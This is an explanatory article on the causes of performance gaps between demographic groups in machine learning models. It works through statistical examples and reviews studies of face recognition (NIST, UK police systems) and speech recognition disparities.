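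Chen and colleagues tried the method on census records of 32,561 people, training a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8 percent of high-earning women and 38.8 percent of high-earning men. It wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1 percent of lower-earning men and 3.3 percent of lower-earning women. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high earners by 40 percent. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that unlimited data would reduce that gap from 6 points to about 4 but leave the gap in false positives at about 8 points.

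They estimated the noise at 10 to 19 percent for men and 4 to 7 percent for women by comparing each person with the most similar people in the data. Such estimates are rough. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that the best possible model is usually unavailable, so researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly.

Noise also depends on which variables the records contain. Among managers and executives, the income model missed 41.2 percent of high-earning women but only 15.7 percent of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain more of men's pay than of women's in those jobs. If so, finer job categories might shrink the gap.

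### When more data on a group helps

People often blame a gap on too few training examples from the group the model does worse for. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, explain that this shortage can raise bias and variance but never noise. A model with limited flexibility will fit the majority, because most of its training error comes from them. A very flexible model could fit both groups, but it may learn a poor rule for the minority from so few examples.

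A shortage of training examples from one group may not matter if the same rule works for everyone. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They continued training an already trained model on each of eleven equal-sized datasets, in which one group's share of the examples ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They repeated the experiment for many ways of dividing chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments into groups. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any. The skin model was almost 10 percent less accurate on photographs from one source if its further training included none of them.

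Alloula and colleagues found that a group gained more from additional examples when the model's internal representation already separated it from other groups, since what the model learns from one group then carries over less to another. Three common explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Some groups gained nothing even though they were rare in the original training data, the original model handled them badly, or they had an unusual proportion of positive cases.

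Intensive care records also suggest that a model's performance for a group doesn't depend only on the group's size. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Its error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, though they made up only 3.4 percent of the total and white patients made up 70.8 percent. In a study of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, Petersen and colleagues found that replacing some men in the training data with women slightly improved the results for both sexes. They suggest this can happen when the same rule fits both groups but one group's data are less noisy.

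A small group also makes the gap hard to measure. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) divides hospital patients into 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance to check predictions of death. The combinations contain between 9 and 817 patients, and half of them contain five deaths or fewer. With five deaths, one more miss raises the false negative rate by 20 percentage points, so a large gap can arise by chance. A real gap can also go unnoticed. The health technology company Anterior, in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), treats a finding of no gap as inconclusive unless the test had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size.

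### Noisier inputs

Petersen and colleagues describe a 2020 study of AI systems that diagnose diseases from chest X-rays. Even when the researchers trained a system only on women, it did worse on women than on men for some conditions, including collapsed lungs. A shortage of women in the training data cannot explain this gap. Breast tissue obscures part of the chest on an X-ray, so the image may carry less information about a woman's lungs.

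Petersen and colleagues call such a task intrinsically harder for one group, meaning that it is harder with the given inputs even for the best possible model. A different kind of scan might therefore help, just as a brighter lamp can help with face detection. Missing information can also make a task harder. If a disease depends partly on hormone levels that fluctuate more in women, a model without hormone measurements will predict it less well for women.

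Khani and Liang (2019) showed in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that a gap can appear even when the inputs are equally noisy for everyone. Suppose a college wants to know how much applicants know but sees only their exam scores. Two groups of equal size have average knowledge of 60 and 40, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. The exam adds random error with a variance of 50 to everyone's score.

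The variance of knowledge across all applicants is 200, with 100 within the groups and 100 between them. The variance of the score's error is 50, so the best straight-line prediction moves from the overall average of 50 toward the applicant's score by 200 ÷ (200 + 50), or 80 percent of the distance. The average prediction is 50 + 0.8 × 10, or 58, for the group that averages 60, and 42 for the group that averages 40. On average, the model underrates the first group by 2 points and overrates the second by 2. More applicants would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

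Telling the model which group each applicant belongs to makes its average prediction right for both groups, but it creates another inequality. The model now starts at the group's average and moves 100 ÷ (100 + 50), or two-thirds, of the way toward the applicant's score. Two applicants whose true knowledge is 50 will on average receive predictions of 53.3 and 46.7, depending on their group. Khani and Liang found the same trade-off in general. Adding noise to the inputs widened the gap in data on crime rates and school grades, where the groups' averages and spreads differed, but not in data on law students, where the groups were similar.

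### Different base rates

Suppose the inputs are equally good for everyone and the model is Bayes-optimal. Each patient has either a 20 or a 60 percent risk of a disease, and the model reports the risk correctly. The hospital treats everyone whose risk is above 50 percent. Group A has more high-risk patients than group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 60% risk | 50 | 20 |
| Patients at 20% risk | 50 | 80 |
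| Patients who have the disease | 40 | 28 |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| All errors | 30% | 24% |

The model misses more than half of the sick patients in group B and a quarter of those in group A, even though every risk it reports is accurate and the hospital uses the same cutoff for everyone. Most of group B's cases occur among its many low-risk patients, whom the hospital does not treat. Group A has a lower false negative rate but does worse on the other two measures. The error rates would be the same whether group A's higher risk came from smoking, polluted air or genes.

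Sensitivity can depend on the base rate, though researchers sometimes assume it does not. In the table above, a perfect model has a sensitivity of 75 percent for group A and 43 percent for group B, because most of group A's sick patients are high-risk and most of group B's are low-risk. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines groups of patients whose X-rays a system had checked for an enlarged heart. Across groups, the share with the condition ranged from 8 to 61 percent, accuracy from 61 to 92 percent, and sensitivity from 10 to 98 percent. The study concludes from the range in sensitivity that base rates alone cannot explain the gaps, but that conclusion depends on sick patients looking alike in every group.

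A model can have different error rates for two groups even when their base rates are nearly equal. In the intensive care data, 10.3 percent of Hispanic patients and 10.9 percent of Black patients died, yet Chen and colleagues found very different error rates for the two groups.

### Who gets into the data

Hospital records cover only people who reached the hospital, and a study may recruit sick people more readily from one neighborhood than another. Pfohl and colleagues showed that a Bayes-optimal model trained on people selected in such ways remains right for everyone if selection depends only on the inputs the model uses. If selection depends on the outcome, the model's risk scores are wrong for the full population, and if it depends on both the outcome and the group, they can be wrong by different amounts for different groups.

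In one simulation, the data include 80 percent of the people without the outcome from each group. They include 50 percent of the people with the outcome from the first group but only 25 percent from the second. If each group has 200 people whose true risk is 50 percent, 100 in each group have the outcome and 100 do not. The data then contain 50 people with the outcome and 80 without it from the first group, which makes the risk look like 38 percent. From the second group they contain 25 and 80, which makes it look like 24 percent.

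A perfect model of these data would give one group lower risk scores than the other, even though their true risks are equal. As with the invented hospital's cost records, checking the scores against the same data or collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

### Four ways groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues presented their work at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to describe how inputs, outcomes and group membership are related. In some tasks the inputs help cause the outcome, as when smoking and age affect the risk of a heart attack. In others the outcome causes the inputs, as when pneumonia leaves shadows on an X-ray. Groups can differ in two simple ways in each kind of task:

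- Covariate shift: the groups have different inputs, but people with the same inputs have the same risk. For example, one group smokes more.
- Outcome shift: the groups have the same inputs, but the same inputs go with different risks, because something unrecorded also affects the outcome.
- Label shift: the outcome is more common in one group, but it looks the same in both.
- Presentation shift: the outcome is equally common, but it looks different.

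Real groups can differ in several ways at once. In none of these cases does even a Bayes-optimal model guarantee equal performance.

The diagrams for covariate shift and label shift have no arrow from group membership to the inputs or the outcome. Instead, an unobserved factor that is distributed differently in the groups affects the inputs, the outcome or both. The diagram would look the same whether that factor was air pollution, access to a doctor or a genetic variant. An auditor can identify covariate shift or label shift from the data, but cannot tell from the shift alone whether its cause is intrinsic.

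### Controlling for a variable

To find out whether a difference between groups accounts for a gap, an auditor can control for it, which means comparing the groups after making its distribution the same in both. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 10 percent of clear cases and 40 percent of ambiguous ones. In group A, 20 percent of cases are ambiguous, and in group B, 60 percent are. The overall error rates are:

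- group A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%
- group B: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28%

The model makes almost twice as many errors for group B as for group A, but within each type of case the two groups have the same error rate. If an auditor gives group A's ambiguous cases extra weight, so that they count for 60 percent of that group's total, group A's error rate rises to 28 percent, the same as group B's.

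Pfohl and colleagues use a version of this method. They weight the whole population so that its distribution of some variable matches one group's, then compare the model's performance on the weighted population with its performance on that group. The variables they consider are the inputs, the true outcome and the model's risk score. Which one removes the gap depends on how the groups differ and whether the model has access to each person's group.

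| How the groups differ | Removes the gap if a Bayes-optimal model ignores group | Removes the gap if a Bayes-optimal model uses group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs or risk score | Inputs or risk score |
| Label shift | Outcome | Risk score |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a mixture | None of the three | Risk score |

Controlling for the risk score accounts for the gap in every case in the last column because a Bayes-optimal model that uses group membership is calibrated within each group. Among people with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent of each group have the outcome, so the model has the same error rate for each group at that score. Any gap must come from one group having a larger share of people with uncertain scores, near the decision threshold.

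Pfohl and colleagues also tested these controls on census survey data from California, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. One task was to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who did ranged from 20 percent of Hispanic workers to 50 percent of white workers. The other task was to predict whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. In that sample, 29 percent of Asian people and 51 percent of Black people had it.

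When the model predicted income, giving it each person's race or ethnicity improved the predictions only slightly, and the inputs explained much of the gap in performance. People of different races with similar schooling, occupations and working hours had fairly similar chances of earning over $50,000. This result does not explain why the groups differ in schooling and occupation.

For public insurance, adding race or ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, and controlling for the inputs did not generally remove the gaps. Something missing from the inputs must therefore affect enrollment and differ between groups. Household income is a plausible candidate, since Medicaid eligibility usually depends on it and the model had only each person's own income. Nobody would take the remaining gap as evidence of an inborn tendency to enroll, yet it has the same statistical form as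 the finding in the IQ debate that ancestry still predicts scores after researchers control for the variables they have.

### What an explained gap leaves open

In the example with error rates of 16 and 28 percent, the ambiguity of the cases explains the whole gap. Suppose a case is ambiguous because the patient's doctor never ordered a certain blood test, which doctors skipped for 20 percent of patients in group A and 60 percent in group B. Without the result, even a Bayes-optimal model might err 40 percent of the time, so the gap would count as noise, and more training on the same records would not close it. But if doctors tested group B as often as group A, group B's error rate would fall to 16 percent. The gap comes from how the hospital treats patients, not from anything intrinsic to group B.

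Doctors order tests at different rates for Black and white patients. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) examined more than 870,000 emergency visits by Black and white patients to hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor. In Boston, 69.6 percent of white patients and 60.5 percent of Black patients received a complete blood count. Among patients matched by age, sex, complaint and urgency score, the rates were 63.0 and 61.3 percent.

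These differences are far smaller than in the invented example, and they don't all go in the same direction. Among the matched patients in Boston, 19.3 percent of Black patients and 17.2 percent of white patients had a troponin test, which detects heart damage. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether a difference meant too little testing of one group or too much of the other. They also could not measure the effect on AI models, because that would require knowing the true diagnoses of untested patients. Developers often record such patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, 2022) explains that this adds label bias to the missing information.

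A model can also fit badly when controls explain the gap between groups. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their controls may not distinguish errors any model would make from errors a better model would avoid. Under covariate shift, controlling for the inputs removes the gap for any model that ignores group, even a poor one.

Suppose the diagnostic model errs on 40 percent of ambiguous cases because its developers trained it mostly on group A, which has few of them. Had they trained it on more ambiguous cases, it might err on only 15 percent. The overall error rates would then fall to 11 percent for group A and 13 percent for group B, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2. An auditor who controlled for ambiguity would find no gap in either version of the model, and could wrongly conclude from the first version that group B's cases were simply harder. To notice the problem, the auditor needs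 to know that a better model is possible.

Controlling for the risk score has a similar weakness. A model that gives every patient the average risk as their score cannot pick out sick patients. But if the groups have equal base rates, that score is right on average for both, so the model passes this check.

An auditor who controls for too few variables can blame the wrong group difference, as in the earlier example of hairstyles and gender. Petersen and colleagues note that a model that performs poorly for elderly patients will appear to work badly for women if a larger share of the women than of the men in the data are elderly.

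### Splitting a gap into parts

Controlling for a variable often removes only part of a gap. A standard method in economics for measuring how much is the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973. It divides a wage gap, for example, into a part due to differences in measured characteristics such as schooling, and a part that remains because people in different groups with the same characteristics earn different amounts.

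Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, bring the same idea to AI models. They ask how much of a gap comes from differences in inputs, and how much from differences in the outcome among people with the same inputs. Suppose the diagnostic model now errs on 50 percent of group B's ambiguous cases instead of 40 percent, while everything else stays the same. Group B's error rate rises to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50%, or 34 percent, and the gap to 18 points. To split it, change one thing at a time:

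- Give group A group B's share of ambiguous cases, and its error rate rises from 16 to 28 percent. This part is 12 points.
- Then also give it group B's error rate on ambiguous cases, and the rate rises from 28 to 34 percent. This part is 6 points.

Starting from group B gives a different split. If group B had group A's share of ambiguous cases, its error rate would fall from 34 to 18 percent, so the mix of cases accounts for 16 points of the gap and the difference in error rates on the same kind of case accounts for only 2. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but they differ because the two causes reinforce each other, so no single figure is the true share of the gap due to the mix of cases. Dividing an IQ gap between genes and environment would have the same problem if the effect of each depended on the other.

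The method of Feng and colleagues then divides each part among individual variables. It uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages a variable's contribution over every order in which one could add the variables. In their example, a hospital's model predicts readmissions well for patients in general but badly for those with heart failure. Retraining the model may help if the gap comes from a few diagnoses that are more common among heart failure patients, but if staff merely record those diagnoses differently, the hospital should change its record-keeping.

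An average can also hide which subgroups a model performs poorly for. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a related method that searches for subgroups in which a model's performance has dropped sharply. An expert must first set the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop that matter.

None of these methods shows what caused the part of the gap that remains among people with the same inputs. Feng and colleagues list possible causes, including inherent differences, differences in measurement error, different definitions of the outcome, and missing variables. Economists have often attributed the corresponding part of a wage gap to discrimination, while Jensen treated the part of the IQ gap that measured conditions didn't explain as evidence for genes, but neither conclusion follows from the calculation alone.

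Automatic tools for diagnosing a gap can also fail without warning. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built synthetic medical records in which they knew the cause of every gap, then tested a tool meant to identify it. The tool classified all 144 ordinary cases correctly. When they had it examine the wrong columns, it failed on all 48 cases in which the model itself caused the gap, and gave no sign of failure. An auditor relying on such a tool is in the same position as the chemist in Lewontin's story, who tested the soil for nitrate but not for zinc. Roy and colleagues add that a clean result can mean that no gap exists, that the tool examined the wrong variables, or that the group was too small, and that the report looks the same in all three cases.

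## What have experiments shown about gaps in face and speech recognition?

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament from African and Nordic countries. Across the three programs, the highest error rate was 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later tested new versions of the programs on the same photographs and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

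*Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers, but newspapers widely reported it as a finding about face recognition. Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2023) explain the difference in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*. A gender classifier sorts one photograph into a category, while a face recognition system turns two photographs into lists of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. A program can be bad at guessing the sex of darker-skinned women and still be good at telling them apart, or the reverse.

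### Gaps in false matches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the largest tests of face recognition. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

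False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and were also raised for African American and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

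Grother and colleagues listed "Analyze cause and effect" under the heading "What we did not do". They didn't retrain any algorithm or relate errors to skin tone. The study therefore measures gaps without explaining them, although some patterns in its results are hard to reconcile with particular explanations.

NIST still tests new algorithms, and its summary *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, compares photographs of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. It uses one threshold for everyone, chosen to give 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. Patrick Grother's *Face Recognition* (June 2026) charts results of this kind for one algorithm and men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm falsely matched two Polish men about once in 24,000 comparisons, two Ghanaian men about once in 1,550 and two Vietnamese men about once in 1,600. It matched a Polish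 man with a Ghanaian man no more than about once in a million.

False matches happen mostly between people who resemble each other in age, sex and origin. Grother and colleagues cite a Department of Homeland Security study in which pairing such people made the false positive rate a hundred times higher than pairing people at random. A system with a low false positive rate on random pairs can therefore have a much higher rate among the people it is most likely to confuse.

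The gap can be larger when a system searches a whole database. Grother charted one search algorithm at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of 1 in 500. Searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced a false match 1 time in 16, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

### How a small shift in scores becomes a large gap

A modest shift in scores can produce a hundredfold gap, even though a gap that large suggests that the system can barely handle one group's faces. Suppose that scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 in group A and 1 in group B. Scores for two photographs of the same person have the same spread, but average 6 in group A and 7 in group B.

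| Threshold | False matches, A | False matches, B | Ratio, B to A | True matches missed, A | True matches missed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 44 | 17 | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 43 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 110 | 16% | 2.3% |

The groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation, as in the IQ gap. Most scores still overlap, but operators set thresholds far out in the tail, where a shift of that size has a large effect. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer for both groups but increases the ratio between their false match rates.

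In this example, group B is no harder to recognize than group A, because its two curves are as far apart as group A's. A threshold one point higher would give group B the same error rates as group A. If group B's same-person scores had averaged 6 instead of 7, its curves would overlap more, and no threshold could match both of group A's error rates. At a threshold of 5, the system would have the same false match rate for B as it has for A at 4, but it would miss 16 percent of B's true matches instead of 2.3 percent.

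An auditor therefore needs both error rates to tell a badly placed threshold from poor recognition. Researchers also use d-prime, the distance between the two averages relative to the spread of the scores. Grother and colleagues complain that most reports give only false negative rates. They also complain that academic studies often let the threshold vary between groups, which hides the false positives that a fixed threshold would produce.

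### Tests of police systems

British police search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that match a suspect's. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested version 5.5 of the Cognitec software used for these searches. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the false positive rate at a lower threshold setting was 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The rate for Black women was particularly high.

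Two details suggest that the bias came from the system and its settings. The police were using old software, and Cognitec told the trade publication Biometric Update that later versions had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The threshold was also a choice. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

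The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and says that independent testing found no statistically significant bias, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. This agrees with the 2019 NIST study, in which Idemia was among several developers whose search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives.

In live systems, which scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, whether a test finds significant gaps between groups can depend on the threshold. In the 2023 test of the London Metropolitan Police's system, differences by race, age and sex were not statistically significant at a threshold of 0.6 or above, according to MCTD, a technology policy center at the University of Cambridge. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at 0.58 and 0.56, false positives rose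 and a significant imbalance affecting Black people appeared. A test of another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, gave a similar result. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* says that group differences were not significant at thresholds of 55 and 63, but reports no such finding for the lowest threshold, 50.

A test of too few people can miss a real gap, especially at strict thresholds, where false positives are rare. If a system scans 400 Black volunteers who are not on the watchlist and flags none of them, its actual false positive rate for Black people could still be as high as 0.75 percent, because a system with that rate would flag nobody in about 1 in 20 such tests. A strict threshold still helps, because it exposes fewer people in every group to a false match.

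The contents of a database can also create a gap. Suppose a system wrongly matches two members of the same group once in 10,000 comparisons, in either group, and never matches people from different groups. A police database holds 500 photographs from group A and 2,000 from group B. If the chance of an error accumulates with each comparison, a search for an innocent person produces a false match 4.9 percent of the time in group A and 18.1 percent in group B. The rates differ because the police have more photographs of people from group B. NIST warns that demographic effects grow when the database contains many people from the affected group, although some search algorithms do not accumulate errors this way.

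Some investigators use no threshold and receive a fixed number of candidates, perhaps fifty, for every search. Grother and colleagues point out that the algorithm's false positive gap then no longer matters, because every search for someone outside the database returns wrong candidates. The outcome depends on the person who reviews them. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. The inspectors also found that some searches used blurred photographs and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

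### Are some groups' faces inherently harder to recognize?

Many researchers first blamed gaps in face recognition on training data with too few faces from some groups. Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, describe several attempts to test this by changing the mix of groups in the data. In an early study, Klare and colleagues found that adding Black people and women to the training data improved accuracy for those groups, but balancing the data did not remove the gaps. Wang and colleagues also found that gaps persisted after training on racially balanced data, and hypothesized that some ethnic groups are inherently harder to recognize.

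Wang and colleagues equalized the number of faces and attributed the rest of the gap to the faces themselves, an inference with the same form as Jensen's second step. But data with equal numbers can still differ in other ways, just as the soils in Lewontin's story differed in zinc as well as nitrate. Wu and Bowyer showed that equal numbers of people or images are not enough, because brightness and head pose in the training photographs also matter.

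Gwilliam and colleagues found that training data skewed toward African faces reduced racial gaps more than balanced data did. If the gap that remained with balanced data had been a fixed property of the faces, changing the mix further should not have reduced it. A weaker version of the hypothesis is still possible, that a system needs more examples of some groups to reach the same accuracy. Even then, the difficulty would depend on what the system had already learned and how the photographs were taken, so it would not show that every system must do worse on those groups.

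Comparing algorithms from different countries tests the stronger version. NIST found that most algorithms made many false matches among East Asian faces, but a number of algorithms developed in China made few, sometimes fewer than among white faces. If East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart, those algorithms should have had the same trouble. Experience also matters for people. Grother lists an unfamiliar demographic group among the conditions that make people less accurate at comparing faces.

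The reversal makes training data a likely cause, as Grother and colleagues suggest, but does not prove it. They had not seen the training data and used the developer's location as a stand-in, and developers in different countries may also tune and test their algorithms on different faces. The reversal also concerns East Asian faces, so it does little to explain the high rates among African faces. Stronger evidence about those rates comes from the developers whose search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. One of these algorithms, from NEC, was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested, so a developer can shrink the gap without giving up overall accuracy.

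Training data can act as the X-factor that was so hard to find in the IQ debate. The number of East Asian faces in a system's training data is the same for every East Asian user, so it can shift the whole group's scores while adding little to the differences among its members. An auditor who looked for the cause only in differences within the group would miss it.

A lack of training examples also does not always lead to worse recognition. ArcFace, a widely used open algorithm, learned from photographs of mostly white celebrities. Krishnapriya and colleagues tested it on mugshot-style photographs at a fixed threshold and found that it missed fewer true matches among African Americans than among white people but made more false matches. This is the pattern of group B in the table. They had earlier compared four algorithms on the same photographs. For one of these, the same-person and different-person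 scores were about equally far apart in both groups, so it could tell African American faces apart about as well as it could white faces. A shared threshold still gave the two groups different error rates.

Some faces are inherently hard to tell apart, such as those of twins. Grother names twins and siblings as a cause of high similarity scores between different people, even when a leading algorithm searches 12 million mugshots. But twins cannot explain the gaps between regions. Many algorithms confuse East Asian faces more often, although by Grother's figures twins make up about 1.2 percent of people in East Asia and 3.1 percent in the United States.

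### Does darker skin cause false matches?

News stories have often said that face recognition makes more errors the darker a person's skin. Comparing Black and white people cannot test this, because the groups may also differ in face shape, hairstyle and share of the training data. Krishnapriya and colleagues therefore tested for an effect of skin tone among African American men only.

The experiment used MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photographs with controlled lighting, and two algorithms, ArcFace and an older one. For each algorithm, it took two samples of pairs of different men. One sample had scores just above the threshold that gives 1 false match in 10,000, so these pairs were the most likely to cause errors. The other came from the middle of the score range, where no false matches occur. Three people rated the skin tone in every photograph from I, the lightest, to VI, the darkest,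 and at least two of them agreed on 93 to 96 percent of the photographs.

If darker skin caused false matches, the first sample should have contained more dark-skinned men. But the skin-tone ratings were almost the same in both samples, with V the most common, followed by IV, VI and III. In a second experiment the researchers corrected the colors using the gray background of each photograph, recruited six raters and added an automatic measure of skin tone. They again found no clear difference.

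This counts against the claim that errors increase with each step darker in skin tone. It also rules out skin tone as a cause of the gap between Black and white people only if we assume, as some do in the IQ debate, that a cause works the same way within a group as between groups. Almost none of the photographs were rated I or II. An algorithm could do well on light skin and equally badly on all skin from medium brown to very dark. Skin tone would then cause a gap between the groups, but an experiment with few light-skinned men would not detect its effect.

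The experiment also tested the effect of dark skin without testing the effect of similar skin between the two men in a pair. It covered only false matches in good lighting, so it cannot show whether darker skin leads to missed matches in poor lighting.

Other results make skin tone an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. Pangelinan and colleagues cite a study by Howard and colleagues in which African American men under 40 had more false matches than white men, but those aged 40 or over had fewer. Skin tone alone would not produce a gap that reverses with age. Muthukumar and colleagues, who studied gender classifiers, traced the errors for darker-skinned women more to features such as lips, eyes and cheeks than to skin tone.

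### Lighting and cameras

Photograph quality has a clearer effect on missed matches, or false negatives. In NIST's mugshots, taken with equipment standardized to work well across races, Black people had the lowest false negative rates of any group. In the border crossing photographs, taken quickly and in worse conditions, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. With the good photographs that people submitted for immigration applications, false negatives were so rare that Grother and colleagues found differences between groups hard to measure.

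These comparisons involve different people as well as different cameras. Grother and colleagues also warn that the mugshot result may reflect the time between a person's two photographs, because aging makes matching harder. Still, if a group's ranking goes from best to worst when the photography changes, its faces are probably not inherently hard to match.

Poor lighting obscures darker skin more than lighter skin, as it does in face detection, but NIST notes that too much light can also wash out fair skin. If staff do not adjust the camera for very tall or very short people, it photographs them from an odd angle. Any of these problems can lower the similarity between two photographs of the same person.

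Lighting affects how light or dark a person's skin looks in a photograph. Pangelinan and colleagues describe 150 photographs of one African American man. Automatic skin tone ratings of the originals fell mainly between I and III, because bright reflections on his forehead, nose and cheeks made his skin look lighter. After the researchers corrected the colors, most ratings fell between III and V. An auditor who finds that errors rise with the skin tone measured in photographs could therefore be seeing an effect of exposure. In tests for the Department of Homeland Security, Cook and colleagues found that skin reflectance, the share of light that the skin reflects, predicted performance differences better than race did. They recommended taking photographs under standard conditions.

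Better photography would leave most of the false match gap in place, because NIST finds the gap even in pristine images. NIST attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, but adds that underrepresentation in the training data can shift one group's scores. The two explanations are compatible, because even if some faces share features, whether an algorithm confuses them depends on which features it has learned to compare.

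### Hair and the shape of the face

The gap between men and women provides some of the best evidence about causes. In 2021 Albiero and colleagues compared ArcFace's scores for men and women in white, African American and Asian samples. In all three, two photographs of the same woman tended to get lower scores than two of the same man, and photographs of two different women got higher scores than photographs of two different men. The distributions of same-person and different-person scores were therefore closer together for women, and d-prime was lower. Unlike the shifted scores in the table, this gap can't be fixed by any choice of threshold, because ArcFace was worse at telling women apart.

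Albiero and colleagues found that balancing the training data between men and women did not reduce the gap in face recognition. In the photographs, women's hairstyles often covered more of the face. When they compared men and women with equal amounts of visible face, women had fewer missed matches than men. Makeup also contributed to the gap, since it can change how a woman looks from one photograph to the next. Barocas and colleagues had used hairstyle as an example of a cause that a simple comparison of men and women would miss, and these experiments showed that it was an actual cause.

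Women's higher false match rate may have a different cause. Albiero and colleagues found that photographs of two different women were more similar than photographs of two different men, even before any algorithm had learned to recognize faces, and suggested that this could explain the higher rate. Pangelinan and colleagues give one possible anatomical reason. In measurements of young white adults in North America, the height of the face from the bridge of the nose to the chin averaged 121.3 millimeters in men and 111.8 in women. It also varied more among men, with a standard deviation of 6.8 millimeters against 5.2. If women's faces differ less in height, an algorithm has less information to tell them apart.

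This is the closest that face recognition research comes to an intrinsic cause, meaning inputs that are harder for any system, but it remains a hypothesis about how much information the photographs contain. Width varied slightly more among women than among men, so the measurements are not all consistent. Pangelinan and colleagues tested skin tone, face size and shape, training data and the amount of visible face, and concluded that the amount of visible face appeared to affect accuracy differences most directly.

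Grother reports that men are generally easier to recognize than women, except in their teens. When one algorithm searched for people whose photographs in the database were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens, it missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men. Developers can't prevent teenagers' faces from changing quickly, but a database with newer photographs would avoid much of the problem, so even a difficulty with a biological cause need not lead to errors.

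### Speech recognition

Two people can say exactly the same words, which allows a test of speech recognition that is not possible with faces. Allison Koenecke and colleagues used such a test in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), the source of the gap in five commercial systems that Barocas and colleagues report. They ran systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, and all five systems did worse for Black speakers.

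At the time, a speech recognizer typically had two main parts. An acoustic model related sounds to units of speech, and a language model estimated how likely a sequence of words was. African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, differs from standard American English in pronunciation and grammar, so either part could have caused the gap. A language model trained on few examples of the dialect might reject a correct transcript because it assigned the grammar a low probability.

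To test whether language models or acoustic models caused the gap, Koenecke and colleagues found short phrases that Black and white speakers had both said, word for word. A language model would score these identical phrases the same, yet error rates for Black speakers were still about twice those for white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models caused the gap, probably because developers had trained them on too little speech from Black people.

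The comparison removes the effect of word choice, but region and recording conditions still differed along with race. The Black speakers came from Washington, D.C.; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, North Carolina, while the white speakers came from California. The study also did not retrain any system, so the shortage of training data is an inference from the pattern of errors.

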